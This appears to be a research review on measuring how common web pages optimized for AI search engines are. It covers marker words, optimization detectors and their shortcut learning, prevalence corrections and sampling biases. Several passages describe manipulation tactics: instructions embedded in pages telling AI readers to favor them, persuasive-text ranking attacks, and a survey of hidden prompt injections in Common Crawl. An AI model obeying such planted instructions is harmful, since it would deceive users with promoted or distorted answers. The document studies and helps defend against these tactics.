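A projection becomes less reliable with each additional year because an error in the slope accumulates, as yearly drift between two groups does. The error in the bound can be several times larger when p is close to 1, and collecting more recent documents doesn't reduce it.

A longer baseline gives a steadier estimate of the trend in a word's use. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, fitted trends from 2010 to 2022 to find excess words in engineering abstracts. They then estimated AI use at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025 by comparing the frequency of marker words with their 2022 level rather than with the projected trend. Many of these words were already becoming more common, so the estimates may include some ordinary drift.

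No baseline can show whether a trend would have continued, so Saad and Ting fitted their own model under different assumptions. The model counts markers in proportion to length and uses 392 papers whose authors disclosed using AI to estimate how often markers appear in AI-assisted writing. If the trend from before 2020 continued, the model estimates that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI assistance. If the trend stopped in 2020, the estimate is about 80%. The data can't show which is right, because human writing without any AI influence is no longer available for comparison. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, as the podcast study suggests, while others deliberately avoid it.

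### What happens when a marker becomes famous

In March and April 2024, several studies named words that ChatGPT overuses. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve", "intricate" and other publicized words began to decline in abstracts that April. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors, kept rising. It is a common word that few readers would find suspicious, and the study that singled it out had attracted less attention.

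Geng and Trotta think the words declined mainly because authors started avoiding the famous ones. Other researchers credited GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later decline. Lee's results suggest that models matter as well. A Korean model from late 2024 still favored the markers that peaked that year, while real abstracts later shifted toward words that newer models favor. Both explanations are probably partly right, and under either one an old list of markers stops working.

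At CHI, "delve" fell to 0.06 uses per 10,000 words by 2026, slightly below its level before ChatGPT, while "underscore" kept rising. Of 17 published markers, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 remained that high in 2026. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) also found that 30 of 80 AI-associated terms became less common in 2025.

Growing AI use can look like a decline if AI-assisted papers come to use marker words less often. Suppose 40% of papers are AI-assisted and use a set of markers 3.5 times as often as other papers. The average across all papers is then 2.0 times the rate in unassisted papers. If AI use doubles to 80% but the assisted papers use the markers only 1.5 times as often, the average falls to 1.4. Saad and Ting estimate that the ratio in assisted astronomy papers fell from 3.5 in 2023 to 1.5 in 2026, while AI use grew.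 They separated the two trends by using papers that disclosed AI use to measure how much the ratio had fallen.

Markers of writing for AI readers may fade differently from markers of AI-written text. A scientist loses nothing by deleting "delve", but a publisher who removes statistics from a page may lose citations from chatbots. Publicizing the markers might therefore have little effect by itself on harmless adaptations, though manipulators would still have reason to change tactics. If a feature stops helping pages with AI readers, publishers may replace it with another, and an observer tracking only the old markers would see the decline but miss the replacement.

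## Detectors of optimized pages

Detectors are meant to identify pages that someone changed for AI readers. They use only the text of a single page, with no earlier version and no information about who wrote it. Tracking a corpus can show that pages are changing, but not which ones were changed for AI readers.

Chu and colleagues built a benchmark for detecting optimized pages, and then a detector that does better on it than existing ones. A page counts as optimized if someone applied a GEO method to it, regardless of whether the page is accurate or the edit would win it any citations.

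### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows for certain which pages on the live web are optimized, so Chu and colleagues made their own optimized pages. They chose 400 questions, 100 each on health, finance, technology and travel, and found one informative web page for each. The pages came from 14 websites, including Wikipedia, the BBC, Nature and the World Health Organization, and all predate October 2022. Some newer pages might already be optimized, and using them as unoptimized examples would teach a detector to miss such pages. Some might also have been written by a language model, which would spoil any comparison between human and AI text.

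Counting the AI-polished copy and the AI-written article made from each page, there are 1,200 unoptimized texts. To get 2,000 optimized ones, the researchers applied eight families of methods to the originals and the AI-written articles:

- **Strategy pool:** a model rewrites the page using 3 to 13 strategies at once, such as adding statistics, quotations and search keywords.
- **AutoGEO:** a model rewrites the page according to rules about what AI search engines prefer. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Generative Search Engines like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, got these rules by asking language models to explain the engines' preferences. The light version applies three rules and keeps at least 80% of the words, while the full version applies twelve.
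- **Preference manipulation:** the page gains instructions telling AI readers to favor it, claims of authority and popularity, or both.
- **Role-based rewriting:** a model works out what a student, a professional, a researcher and a decision-maker would ask, then rewrites the page to answer them.
- **Repeated revision:** a model rewrites the page, rates its own work and revises it.
- **Stealthy strategy pool** and **stealthy AutoGEO:** these add an instruction to avoid obvious signs of optimization.
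- **Human editing:** two people apply assigned strategies by hand.

The detectors were trained on texts from 280 of the questions and tested on 602 optimized and 360 unoptimized texts from the other 120.

### A good score for the wrong reason

The main score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pages that really are optimized:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

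A perfect detector would have an F1 score of 1. Optimized texts make up 62.6% of the test, so a detector that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.626, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.770. Three general-purpose language models given only a description of the task had F1 scores between 0.770 and 0.776.

The best existing method was a logistic regression on word frequencies, a simple formula that weights each word and pair of words. It had an F1 of 0.880. Pangram, a commercial service that detects AI-written text, scored 0.876, which is suspicious because it wasn't designed to detect optimization.

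Chu and colleagues divided the test texts into four groups by whether each text was optimized and whether a human or an AI wrote its original version. Polished copies of human pages count as human. Worst-group accuracy, a detector's accuracy in the group where it does worst, was 0.375 for the word-frequency regression and 0.192 for Pangram.

The regression and Pangram both did worst on unoptimized AI-written articles. The published rates imply that the regression wrongly flagged 75 of these 120 articles and 16 of the 240 unoptimized texts of human origin. Pangram wrongly flagged 97 of the AI-written articles and 10 of the texts of human origin.

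Pangram can still get a high F1 because language models produced most of the optimized texts in the benchmark, so AI writing is a fairly good clue to optimization there. This clue, which machine learning researchers would call a shortcut, would fail on the live web, where many publishers use AI to write ordinary pages. An observer who ran such a detector every year would also see an apparent rise in optimization whenever AI writing became more common.

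### Training on pairs

To remove the shortcut, Chu and colleagues used the fact that they had several versions of the same page. Their method, intervention-paired training, compares the detector's scores for two versions. The score z(x) of a text x is the logarithm of the odds that it is optimized, so a score of zero means a probability of 50%. Two penalties, or losses, apply during training:

optimization loss = average of max(0, m − [z(optimized) − z(original)])

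polishing loss = average of |z(polished) − z(original)|

The first loss is zero only if optimizing a page raises its score by at least the margin m, and the second only if polishing leaves the score unchanged. With m set to 2, as in the study, optimization has to multiply the odds by at least about 7.4 for the first loss to be zero.

For example, suppose an original page scores −1.5, its optimized version 0 and its polished version −1.2. Optimization raised the score by 1.5, which is 0.5 short of the margin, so the first loss is 0.5. Polishing moved the score by 0.3, so the second loss is 0.3. The training program then adjusts the detector to reduce

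total loss = classification loss + α × optimization loss + β × polishing loss

where the classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers on single pages, and α and β are both 1. Both texts in a pair have the same original author, so authorship can't explain why one should score higher than the other. Once trained, the detector again needs only one page.

The table shows the effect on ModernBERT, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The last three rows follow from the published rates.

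| | Ordinary training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.862 | 0.944 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.725 | 0.883 |
| Recall | 80% | 92% |
| Unoptimized AI articles flagged | 33 of 120 | 14 of 120 |
| Unoptimized texts of human origin flagged | 3 of 240 | 2 of 240 |

A more direct approach, which penalizes the model for storing any information about authorship, helped less. It reached an F1 of 0.897 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.783.

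The improved detector still partly uses the shortcut. It flags 12% of unoptimized AI articles, compared with about 1% of unoptimized texts of human origin. The same detector flagged 8.9% of pages in search results. The difference may be because the polishing pairs train it to ignore light AI editing, but no pair trains it to ignore articles that an AI wrote from scratch.

In a second test, on 281 new questions, the detector caught 250 of 281 optimized pages and wrongly flagged 3 of 281 unoptimized ones. The unoptimized pages all predate October 2022, so the test doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary AI writing.

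### Light edits and human editors

Recall also varies a lot with the optimization method. The table gives the share of optimized pages that five of the existing detectors caught.

| Detector | Full AutoGEO (28 pages) | Light AutoGEO (26 pages) | Human editing (54 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 100% | 42% | 70% |
| Pangram | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| ModernBERT, ordinary training | 100% | 35% | 44% |
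| Page structure | 100% | 54% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 15% | 4% |

Light edits leave most of the page unchanged, so there is less evidence of optimization to detect. Half of the pages in this family started as AI-written articles, which Pangram usually flags even without optimization, so its 77% is weaker evidence that it detects optimization than it appears.

The human editors typically changed pages more than AutoGEO did (median word overlap with the originals was 0.63, compared with 0.71), so light editing doesn't explain why detectors miss their work. A more likely explanation is that most of these pages started as human text and no language model rewrote them, so a detector that relies on AI style has little evidence to use.

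The page-structure detector counts features such as headings, lists, numbers and citations, and ignores wording. It caught the largest share of human edits of these five detectors, but it also flagged about a third of unoptimized texts. A detector that does poorly on one optimization method may do well on another. When the only change was an inserted instruction to AI readers, ModernBERT caught 5 of 24 pages and Gemini caught all 24.

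Chu and colleagues don't break down the improved detector's recall by method. It missed 50 of the 602 optimized texts, and all 50 could be among the 80 pages with light or human edits. A harder version of the task, in which the detector also had to name the method, provides some indirect evidence on recall by method. Paired training raised the detector's recall for human editing on that task from 33% to 76%, but this was still its lowest recall for any method.

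### Laboratory rewrites and paid articles

Every optimized page in the benchmark was a rewritten informative article. Publishers often work differently. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 466,357 articles that they classify as paid promotion on three Chinese platforms. "Listicles", which rank or recommend products in a category, made up 16% of the articles from the main group of accounts on one platform, Bilibili, in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Among listicle titles from 2026, 63% promised a ranking of a specific number of products, 51% included the year and 50% repeated the words a buyer would search for.

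An article like this has no unoptimized original, because the vendor wrote it from the start to promote a client. To use paired training, a researcher would have to create an unoptimized version, perhaps by commissioning an ordinary article about the same product. The benchmark's human editors don't solve this problem either, since they applied strategies from much the same list as the language models.

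The unoptimized examples are just as unrepresentative, because none of the 14 source websites is an ordinary shop or company site. Product pages contain many short factual claims whether or not they are written for chatbots. For example, the detector flagged an Amazon listing for a phone plan, which Chu and colleagues present as having strong signs of GEO. The signs include brief, repeated statements of the plan's price, its 20 GB of hotspot data and the countries it covers. This may be GEO, but sellers also wrote listings like that before chatbots existed.

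Real paid articles have some recognizable features. Among pages cited by AI assistants, Tang and colleagues found that 42% of those they linked to the network repeated a brand name in the closing paragraph, compared with 16% of pages with no link to it. Used alone, this feature would have poor recall and produce too many false positives, but it could be useful in combination with others.

Such habits can also change quickly. In March 2026, a Chinese national broadcast exposed a GEO service and used ranked lists as its example. The share of the main Bilibili accounts' paid articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with a buyer's question in the title rose from 14% to 22%. The vendors may have been avoiding detection, or their clients may have started asking for something else. Either way, a detector trained on the 2025 articles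 would rely on a format that was becoming less common. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms should examine accounts as well as articles.

Laboratory methods may also be the wrong ones to look for if they don't work in practice. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a way to test whether they do, by publishing rewritten product pages for 80 fictional brands on the live web. Publishers who measure their results would presumably drop methods that failed there, and a detector trained on those methods would miss their replacements.

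### Tactics that a detector has never seen

All eight families appear in both the training and the test texts, so the F1 of 0.944 applies only to tactics the detector was trained on. A stricter test would leave one family out of training and measure recall on it. Some other studies come closer to this test.

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how strongly a text uses five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, unflattering comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. Strong use of any one device is enough to flag the text. They chose the thresholds using attacks in which a program adds persuasive text to a product listing or web passage and revises it until the item ranks first or five attempts have passed. On new attacks of the same kind, the detector caught 90% of those written as step-by-step reasoning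 and 96% of those written as reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. On web passages alone, the detection rates fell to 50% and 77%.

The judge could have relied on length, much as Pangram could have relied on authorship. The attacked texts were so long that a simple length limit caught 87% and 80% of them. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the length limit did no better than chance. The judge still scored an attacked text above an honest one 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the shortening method. But most of the shortened attacks that succeeded scored below the threshold.

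They then kept the same thresholds and tried the nine editing methods from Aggarwal and colleagues' 2023 experiment. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same methods with a different judge, a language model asked whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The table shows the share of edited descriptions that each judge flagged.

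| Edit | Yu and colleagues, about 1% false positives | Nimase and colleagues, 6% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 70% | 76% |
| Added citations | 13% | 63% |
| Added statistics | 3% | 74% |
| Authoritative tone | 2% | 10% |

The higher false-positive rate can't fully explain the gap for statistics. Given one description with added statistics and one without, the first judge scores the edited one higher 75% of the time and the second judge 96% of the time, regardless of any threshold. The instructions probably matter more. Yu and colleagues deliberately told their judge to give low scores to ordinary specifications, because honest listings are full of them. This protects honest sellers, but it also lets made-up numbers through. (They list the company TopCited.ai among their affiliations, and it already uses their detector, though they report its failures in detail.)

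The edits that escape detection are often the ones that raise a product's ranking. The second judge flagged 31% of rewrites that combined all the methods and 18% of those that put a summary for AI readers at the top. For these two methods and for an authoritative tone, over 90% of the products that a rewrite moved to first place passed the judge's filter. A filter for promotional words such as "best" caught a different set of rewrites, including 74% of the combined ones but only 19% of those that added statistics.

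Perplexity filters, a popular alternative, flag text that a language model predicts poorly, such as the garbled strings that some attacks insert. But Nimase and colleagues found that fluent rewrites were more predictable than the originals, so these filters let them through. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, where AI answers used an optimized page as a source 50.3% of the time without a defense and 50.0% with a perplexity filter.

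Li and colleagues also offer the most encouraging evidence on tactics not seen in training. They trained a search-ranking program to place original pages above their optimized versions, using 36 examples from three optimization methods. They then tested it on seven methods, four of them new to it. With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, the share of answers that used the optimized page fell from 45.5% to 10.1%. When they also gave the answering model written advice on choosing sources, protection was about as good against two of the new methods as against the familiar ones, but varied more against the other two.

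This may overstate how well the program recognizes optimization. The training examples pair originals with optimized rewrites but include no pages that a model polished without optimizing, so the program may have learned to demote any AI-rewritten text. The program only reranks pages, so an observer can't use it to count optimized pages without further work.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) includes a control for harmless rewriting. Its detector is meant to flag rewrites that distort information and ignore benign optimization, whereas Chu and colleagues would want benign optimization flagged. The detector reduced the attacks' success by 48% on the main test and by 60% when GPT-5.5 had written the attacks, so it seems to recognize more than one model's style. In 25 cases where the attack beat every other defense on all three models tested, the detector caught only 36% to 40%.

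A detector can do as badly on unfamiliar kinds of ordinary pages as on unfamiliar tactics. Nimase and colleagues set their judge's threshold so that it flagged 5% of unedited descriptions in four collections of texts. The same threshold flagged 43% of unedited descriptions in a fifth collection. An observer who applies a detector to a new kind of website therefore needs to remeasure its false-positive rate on pages of that kind that are known to be unoptimized. Martinez warns that a strict filter may penalize small publishers that are legitimately describing their own products, and a check based only on encyclopedias and large news sites would not reveal this.

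## From flagged pages to a prevalence estimate

Chu and colleagues also ran their improved detector on pages from real search results. They took 1,000 queries from a collection of real searches released in 2020. For each query, they used the links from the ordinary Google results and the links to sources that Google's Gemini model attached to its answer. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) had collected both sets of links in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Chu and colleagues downloaded the pages in late July 2026 and got usable text from 10,095 of them.

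The detector flagged 898 pages, or 8.90%. It flagged 8.14% of pages from Google Search and 9.09% of those from Gemini. For the query "picot examples nursing", about a format for clinical research questions, it flagged two of five readable pages from Google and four of five from Gemini. One flagged page, titled "50 Nursing PICOT Question Ideas With Examples", could just as well be ordinary SEO.

The flagged share was higher among more recently modified pages. The "other years" row follows by subtraction from the published totals.

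| Last modified | Pages | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 | 4 | 2.42% |
| 2024 | 299 | 21 | 7.02% |
| 2025 | 578 | 74 | 12.80% |
| 2026 | 642 | 105 | 16.36% |
| Other years | 292 | 12 | 4.1% |
| No usable date | 8,119 | 682 | 8.40% |

Chu and colleagues call the rise a descriptive trend rather than evidence that more publishers are optimizing. They also rated 69% of the 6,663 citations on the flagged pages as hard to verify, mostly because the citations led to promotional or user-written sources. They didn't rate citations on unflagged pages, so we can't tell whether 69% is unusual.

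### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A detector flags some of the optimized pages and, by mistake, some of the others:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies it to antibody tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flagged 14%. The formula gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is the true share.

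Correcting for detection errors sometimes barely changes the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned AI agent add-ons for security flaws and flagged 26.1% of them. Correcting this figure with error rates from 200 hand-checked add-ons gave 26.5%, because the missed flaws and the false alarms nearly canceled out. False alarms distort the estimate much more when the thing being counted is rare.

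On the benchmark, the detector had a recall of 91.7% and wrongly flagged 4.4% of unoptimized texts. At these rates, a flagged share of 8.90% implies a prevalence of 5.1%, and nearly half of the flagged pages would be false alarms.

But the 4.4% averages a rate of 11.7% for AI-written articles and 0.8% for texts of human origin. A third of the benchmark's unoptimized texts are AI-written, and there is no reason to expect the same mix in search results.

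If every unoptimized page were AI-written, the false-positive rate would be 11.7% and the corrected prevalence would be −3.5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative estimate whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. Here, the negative estimate suggests that the assumed error rate is probably wrong for these pages, and replacing it with zero, as some researchers do, would hide that.

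### When AI writing grows as well

A constant false-positive rate would not create a false trend. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on computer-designed drugs, shows that false positives cancel out of the difference between two samples if the error rates are the same in both. The detector would then understate the change. With a 4.4% false-positive rate in both years, the measured rise of 9.3 percentage points between 2024 and 2026 would be 10.7 points after correction.

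The false-positive rate probably isn't constant, since the detector wrongly flags AI-written articles more often and these have become more common. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-written articles made up 20% of unoptimized pages in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 60% in 2026. The false-positive rate for 2026 is then 0.6 × 11.7% + 0.4 × 0.8%, or 7.3%, and the corrected prevalence is (16.4 − 7.3)/(91.7 − 7.3), or 10.7%.

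| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of unoptimized pages (assumed) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| Flagged share | 7.0% | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| Corrected prevalence | 4.5% | 8.8% | 10.7% |

The rise shrinks by a third, from 9.3 points to 6.2, but prevalence still more than doubles.

AI writing has probably grown less than this. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 33% of English-only pages in a large public web archive contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up about 17 points since January 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that only 10% of English pages from the same archive a month earlier showed signs of AI authorship, but over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release did. Both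 groups used the same open detector, but they set different thresholds, and only Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. If the AI-written share was 10% in 2024 and 35% in 2026, the corrected prevalence rises from 5.7% to 13.5%, and the rise shrinks by only a sixth.

I'd worry more about the assumption that the detector flags 11.7% of ordinary AI-written pages, which is based on just 120 articles by eight language models. With AI-written shares of 20% and 60%, the rise would disappear if the detector actually flagged just under 25% of those pages, because the prevalence estimate would then be about 1.7% in both years. That rate is plausible, since the same model flagged 27.5% of the AI-written articles before paired training.

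Error rates can also be much higher on the web than on a benchmark. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks. Among pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text, it flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They therefore used the old pages to estimate a separate false-positive rate for each kind of page, and let the rates shift after 2021.

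Chu and colleagues' second test had a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but its unoptimized pages all predate ChatGPT, so that rate doesn't apply to AI-written pages. Applying it to the survey anyway, with the matching recall of 0.89, would give a prevalence of 6.8% for 2024 and 17.4% for 2026, a steeper rise than in the raw data.

The survey's 292 pages dated outside 2023–2026 allow a rough check of the false-positive rate. They are presumably mostly older, so few publishers could have optimized them for chatbots. The detector flagged 4.1% of them, about five times its rate on the benchmark's texts of human origin. Using 4.1% as the false-positive rate for human-written pages, and keeping the table's other assumptions, lowers the estimates to 1.6% for 2024 and 9.3% for 2026. The rise between those years grows to 7.7 points because human-written pages make up more of the 2024 group.

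The recall estimate may also be too high, because the benchmark tests only tactics that the detector saw in training. If the detector catches only 60% of the optimized pages in the survey, the table's estimates become 7.1% for 2024 and 17.1% for 2026. The correction stops being useful when recall is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that missed most of the errors it was meant to find and flagged nothing in one batch, and no formula could recover the true rate from such results.

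All of these figures also have sampling error from the survey and from the two tests that measured recall and the false-positive rate. Even if the assumed AI-written shares are correct, a 95% interval for the 6.2-point rise runs from about 1 to 11 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of dated pages. The true interval is probably wider because pages from the same website tend to resemble each other.

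### What a modification date means

Only 1,976 of the 10,095 pages (19.57%) had a usable modification date. The detector flagged 10.9% of these and 8.4% of the rest, so pages with dates are not a random sample. Bestvater and colleagues had a similar problem. The Pew Research Center, which published their study, reports that only 10% to 15% of pages had publication dates and warns that its figure for recent pages describes content with dates rather than the whole web.

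Having a date may itself be a sign of optimization. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) lists machine-readable dates and visible updates among its principles for getting cited. Publishers have some reason to follow this advice, since *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports that adding only an artificial date to a passage shifted its ranking, and that all seven models tested favored newer dates. Publishers that optimize their pages are therefore more likely to give them recent dates, which would exaggerate the trend.

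The year also doesn't show when a page was optimized. The "2024" group consists of pages whose last edit, as of July 2026, was in 2024. A page optimized in 2024 and edited again in 2026 counts under 2026.

Grouping pages by the date of their last edit could show a rise in optimization even if it had stopped. Suppose publishers had optimized 100 of 1,000 pages by the end of 2024 and none since. In 2026, owners edit 80% of the optimized pages and 30% of the others, because companies that optimize also tend to keep their pages current. Of the 350 pages last edited in 2026, 80 are optimized, or 23%, compared with 20 of the 650 older pages, or 3%. Correcting for the detector's error rates would not fix this, because a perfect detector would produce the same pattern.

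The survey also has a bias in the other direction. Grossman and colleagues collected the links in December 2025, so pages first published in 2026 normally can't appear. If new pages are optimized more often than edited old ones, the survey understates the figure for 2026.

Archived copies would solve most of these problems. A researcher could find each page as it stood in mid-2024, mid-2025 and mid-2026 and run the detector on all three versions. This would compare the same pages over time without relying on the dates their owners gave them. The archive would still miss some pages, and a fair comparison would also need the pages that ranked well in 2024 but have since dropped out of the results.

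### Pages that are missing

The two lists contained 13,985 different addresses, and Chu and colleagues recovered usable text from 72.18% of them. In over half of the failures, the website's server kept refusing the request. In another fifth, the site's robots.txt file forbade the visit or was unavailable.

Sites that block crawlers differ from those that allow them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file used it to block at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers has little reason to write for them, so leaving its pages out of the sample would make optimization look more common than it is. If the detector would have flagged none of the missing pages, the overall share of flagged pages would fall from 8.90% to 6.4%.

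The effect on the trend is harder to predict. News sites update their pages often, so the survey may have lost unoptimized pages mainly from the most recent groups, which would exaggerate the rise. But online shops may also block automated visitors, and losing their pages could make the rise look smaller.

If optimization helps a page appear in search results, optimized pages will also make up a larger share of those results than of the whole web. A page that still ranked in late 2025 but hadn't been edited since 2024 is probably a stable reference page rather than a sales page, which would make the 2024 figure too low and the rise too steep.

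The prevalence estimate also depends on the mix of websites sampled. The detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages, 19 of 434 YouTube pages and 11 of 54 Amazon pages. Wikipedia was one of the sources of unoptimized examples in training, so its zero is weak evidence. But the detector also flagged none of the 53 pages from Britain's National Health Service, which was not a training source. A survey with more shopping queries would probably report a higher prevalence even if no publisher had changed its pages.

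The same problem affects the comparison between Google and Gemini. For the 965 queries with usable pages from both, the average flagged share was 1.43 percentage points higher for Gemini (95% interval 0.46 to 2.41). Gemini may favor optimized pages, or it may draw on more AI-written pages, which are more often flagged by mistake. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini draws less on popular sites than Google Search does, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, compared with 11.6% for the most connected. If the AI-written share of unoptimized pages were about 14 points higher for Gemini, false positives alone would explain the gap.

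Grossman and colleagues also list 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Gemini never cited. All of them opt out through the crawler setting that Google provides for this purpose. Their absence may raise the flagged share of Gemini's citations even if optimizing a page does not make Gemini more likely to cite it.

### A small labeled sample from each year

People could check the detector on the survey's own pages instead of relying on error rates from a benchmark. Since the detector has already sorted the pages, the estimate for each year is

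prevalence = flagged share × share of flagged pages that are optimized + unflagged share × share of unflagged pages that are optimized

There are only 126 flagged pages from 2024 and 2026 combined, so labelers could read them all, along with a random sample of 200 unflagged pages from each year. The table uses invented results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pages judged optimized | 12 of 21 | 60 of 105 |
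| Unflagged pages judged optimized | 2 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Estimated prevalence | 4.9% | 11.0% |

This method requires 526 labels but no assumption about how common AI writing was in either year. The labels capture any change in the detector's errors. The unflagged pages are the main source of uncertainty because there are so many of them. Finding 4 optimized pages out of 200 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 5%, which adds between 0.7 and 4.2 points to the 2026 estimate. Extra labels would therefore be most useful on unflagged pages.

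The prevalence estimate has to reflect the uncertainty in the labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) repeats a Rogan–Gladen correction, based on 164 labeled pairs of review comments, 10,000 times, redrawing both the main data and the error rates each time. The same approach works here, ideally with whole websites redrawn rather than single pages.

Labelers should not know a page's date or whether the detector flagged it. Someone who expects optimization to be growing may be more likely to label the same paragraph as optimized if it comes from 2026. Researchers would need to remove dates from the text and shuffle pages from different years together. They should also include some AI-written articles that they know nobody optimized, since people may mistake AI style for optimization, just as detectors do.

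Even careful labelers can't be certain whether a live page was written for AI readers, because two identical pages can have different histories. For example, outsiders can't tell whether the seller of the Amazon phone plan wrote for chatbots or for shoppers. People disagree even on easier questions. Two annotators who sorted cited sources into three levels of accountability agreed 80% of the time.

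The prevalence estimate can also vary several-fold depending on how strictly labelers define optimization. Tang and colleagues attributed between 4.5% and 20% of the pages cited by nine AI search systems to a single promotional network, depending on how strict their rule was. A prevalence study could likewise report a range, from the share of pages that every labeler considers optimized to the share that at least one does.

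Earlier versions of a page would help, because a block of questions and answers added in 2025 is better evidence of optimization for AI readers than one that has been there since 2015. Publishers could settle some cases by saying whether they optimized a page for AI readers, though those who reply to a survey may not be typical. The change in prevalence between two years may be easier to estimate than the prevalence in either year, because labelers who are consistently too strict or too lenient will make similar mistakes in both.

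## Traces that only a machine would read

Labelers may never agree on whether a seller wrote a phone-plan listing for shoppers or for chatbots. They would have much less trouble with a hidden paragraph in which the seller asks AI systems to recommend the plan. No browser displays it, so the seller can't have written it for shoppers.

The strength of a trace as evidence depends on how much more often it appears on pages written for AI readers than on other pages. Suppose 5% of pages are written for AI readers, and 60% of those pages contain statistics, compared with 40% of the rest. Finding statistics on a page raises the chance that someone wrote it for AI readers from 5% to only 7%. Suppose also that a hidden message to AI systems appears on one in 1,000 of the pages written for AI readers and one in a million of the rest. Finding such a message raises the chance from 5% to 98%. Not finding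 one leaves it at about 5%, because almost all pages written for AI readers lack a hidden message too.

Invisible text counts as evidence only if it addresses AI systems or the site shows it to them alone. Plenty of invisible text has other purposes, such as image descriptions for blind visitors, summaries for search engines and notes that programmers leave for each other.

### Instructions embedded in web pages

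Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for prompt injections, which are pieces of text that give instructions to AI systems. Their search covered about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is the part of an address that names the server, such as www.example.com).

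A search for 3,963 typical phrases gave 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, labeling near-identical ones together. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages (about 8 per million) and 285 hosts (about 11 per million).

The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages. It includes cases the researchers found by searching directly for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers. These targeted searches supplied about a fifth of the cases but 86% of the 2,042 hosts, so the full set of cases is useful for describing the instructions but not for estimating how common they are.

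About 70% of the 15,387 instructions were in parts of the code or the server's response that browsers never display. When the researchers opened the pages containing the rest in a browser in January 2026, about a third of those instructions had disappeared. Of those that remained, 92% were hidden from view.

54 templates account for 95% of the cases, which makes it hard to say how many people were involved. One template appeared on 1,463 pages of only two hosts, probably because one or two site owners applied it everywhere. Another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts, which could also reflect a single decision if those hosts share an owner or a piece of software.

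The table groups the instructions by aim. Some have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, for instance by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI systems reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote something, for instance by asking for citations or good reviews | 1,521 | 139 |
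| Obtain confidential data | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Only about a tenth of the cases are promotional. Far more are attempts to keep AI systems away or spoil their work. Site owners who do this have also adapted to AI readers, but their aim is the opposite of seeking citations, so a study of GEO should count only the promotional cases. Those cases are concentrated too, with 542 demands for citations on two hosts.

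The person who wrote an instruction isn't always the site's operator. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instructions. Most of the rest were in material other people supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts.

Embedded instructions rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 different instructions, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. An embedded instruction therefore shows that someone tried to influence AI systems, but not that they succeeded.

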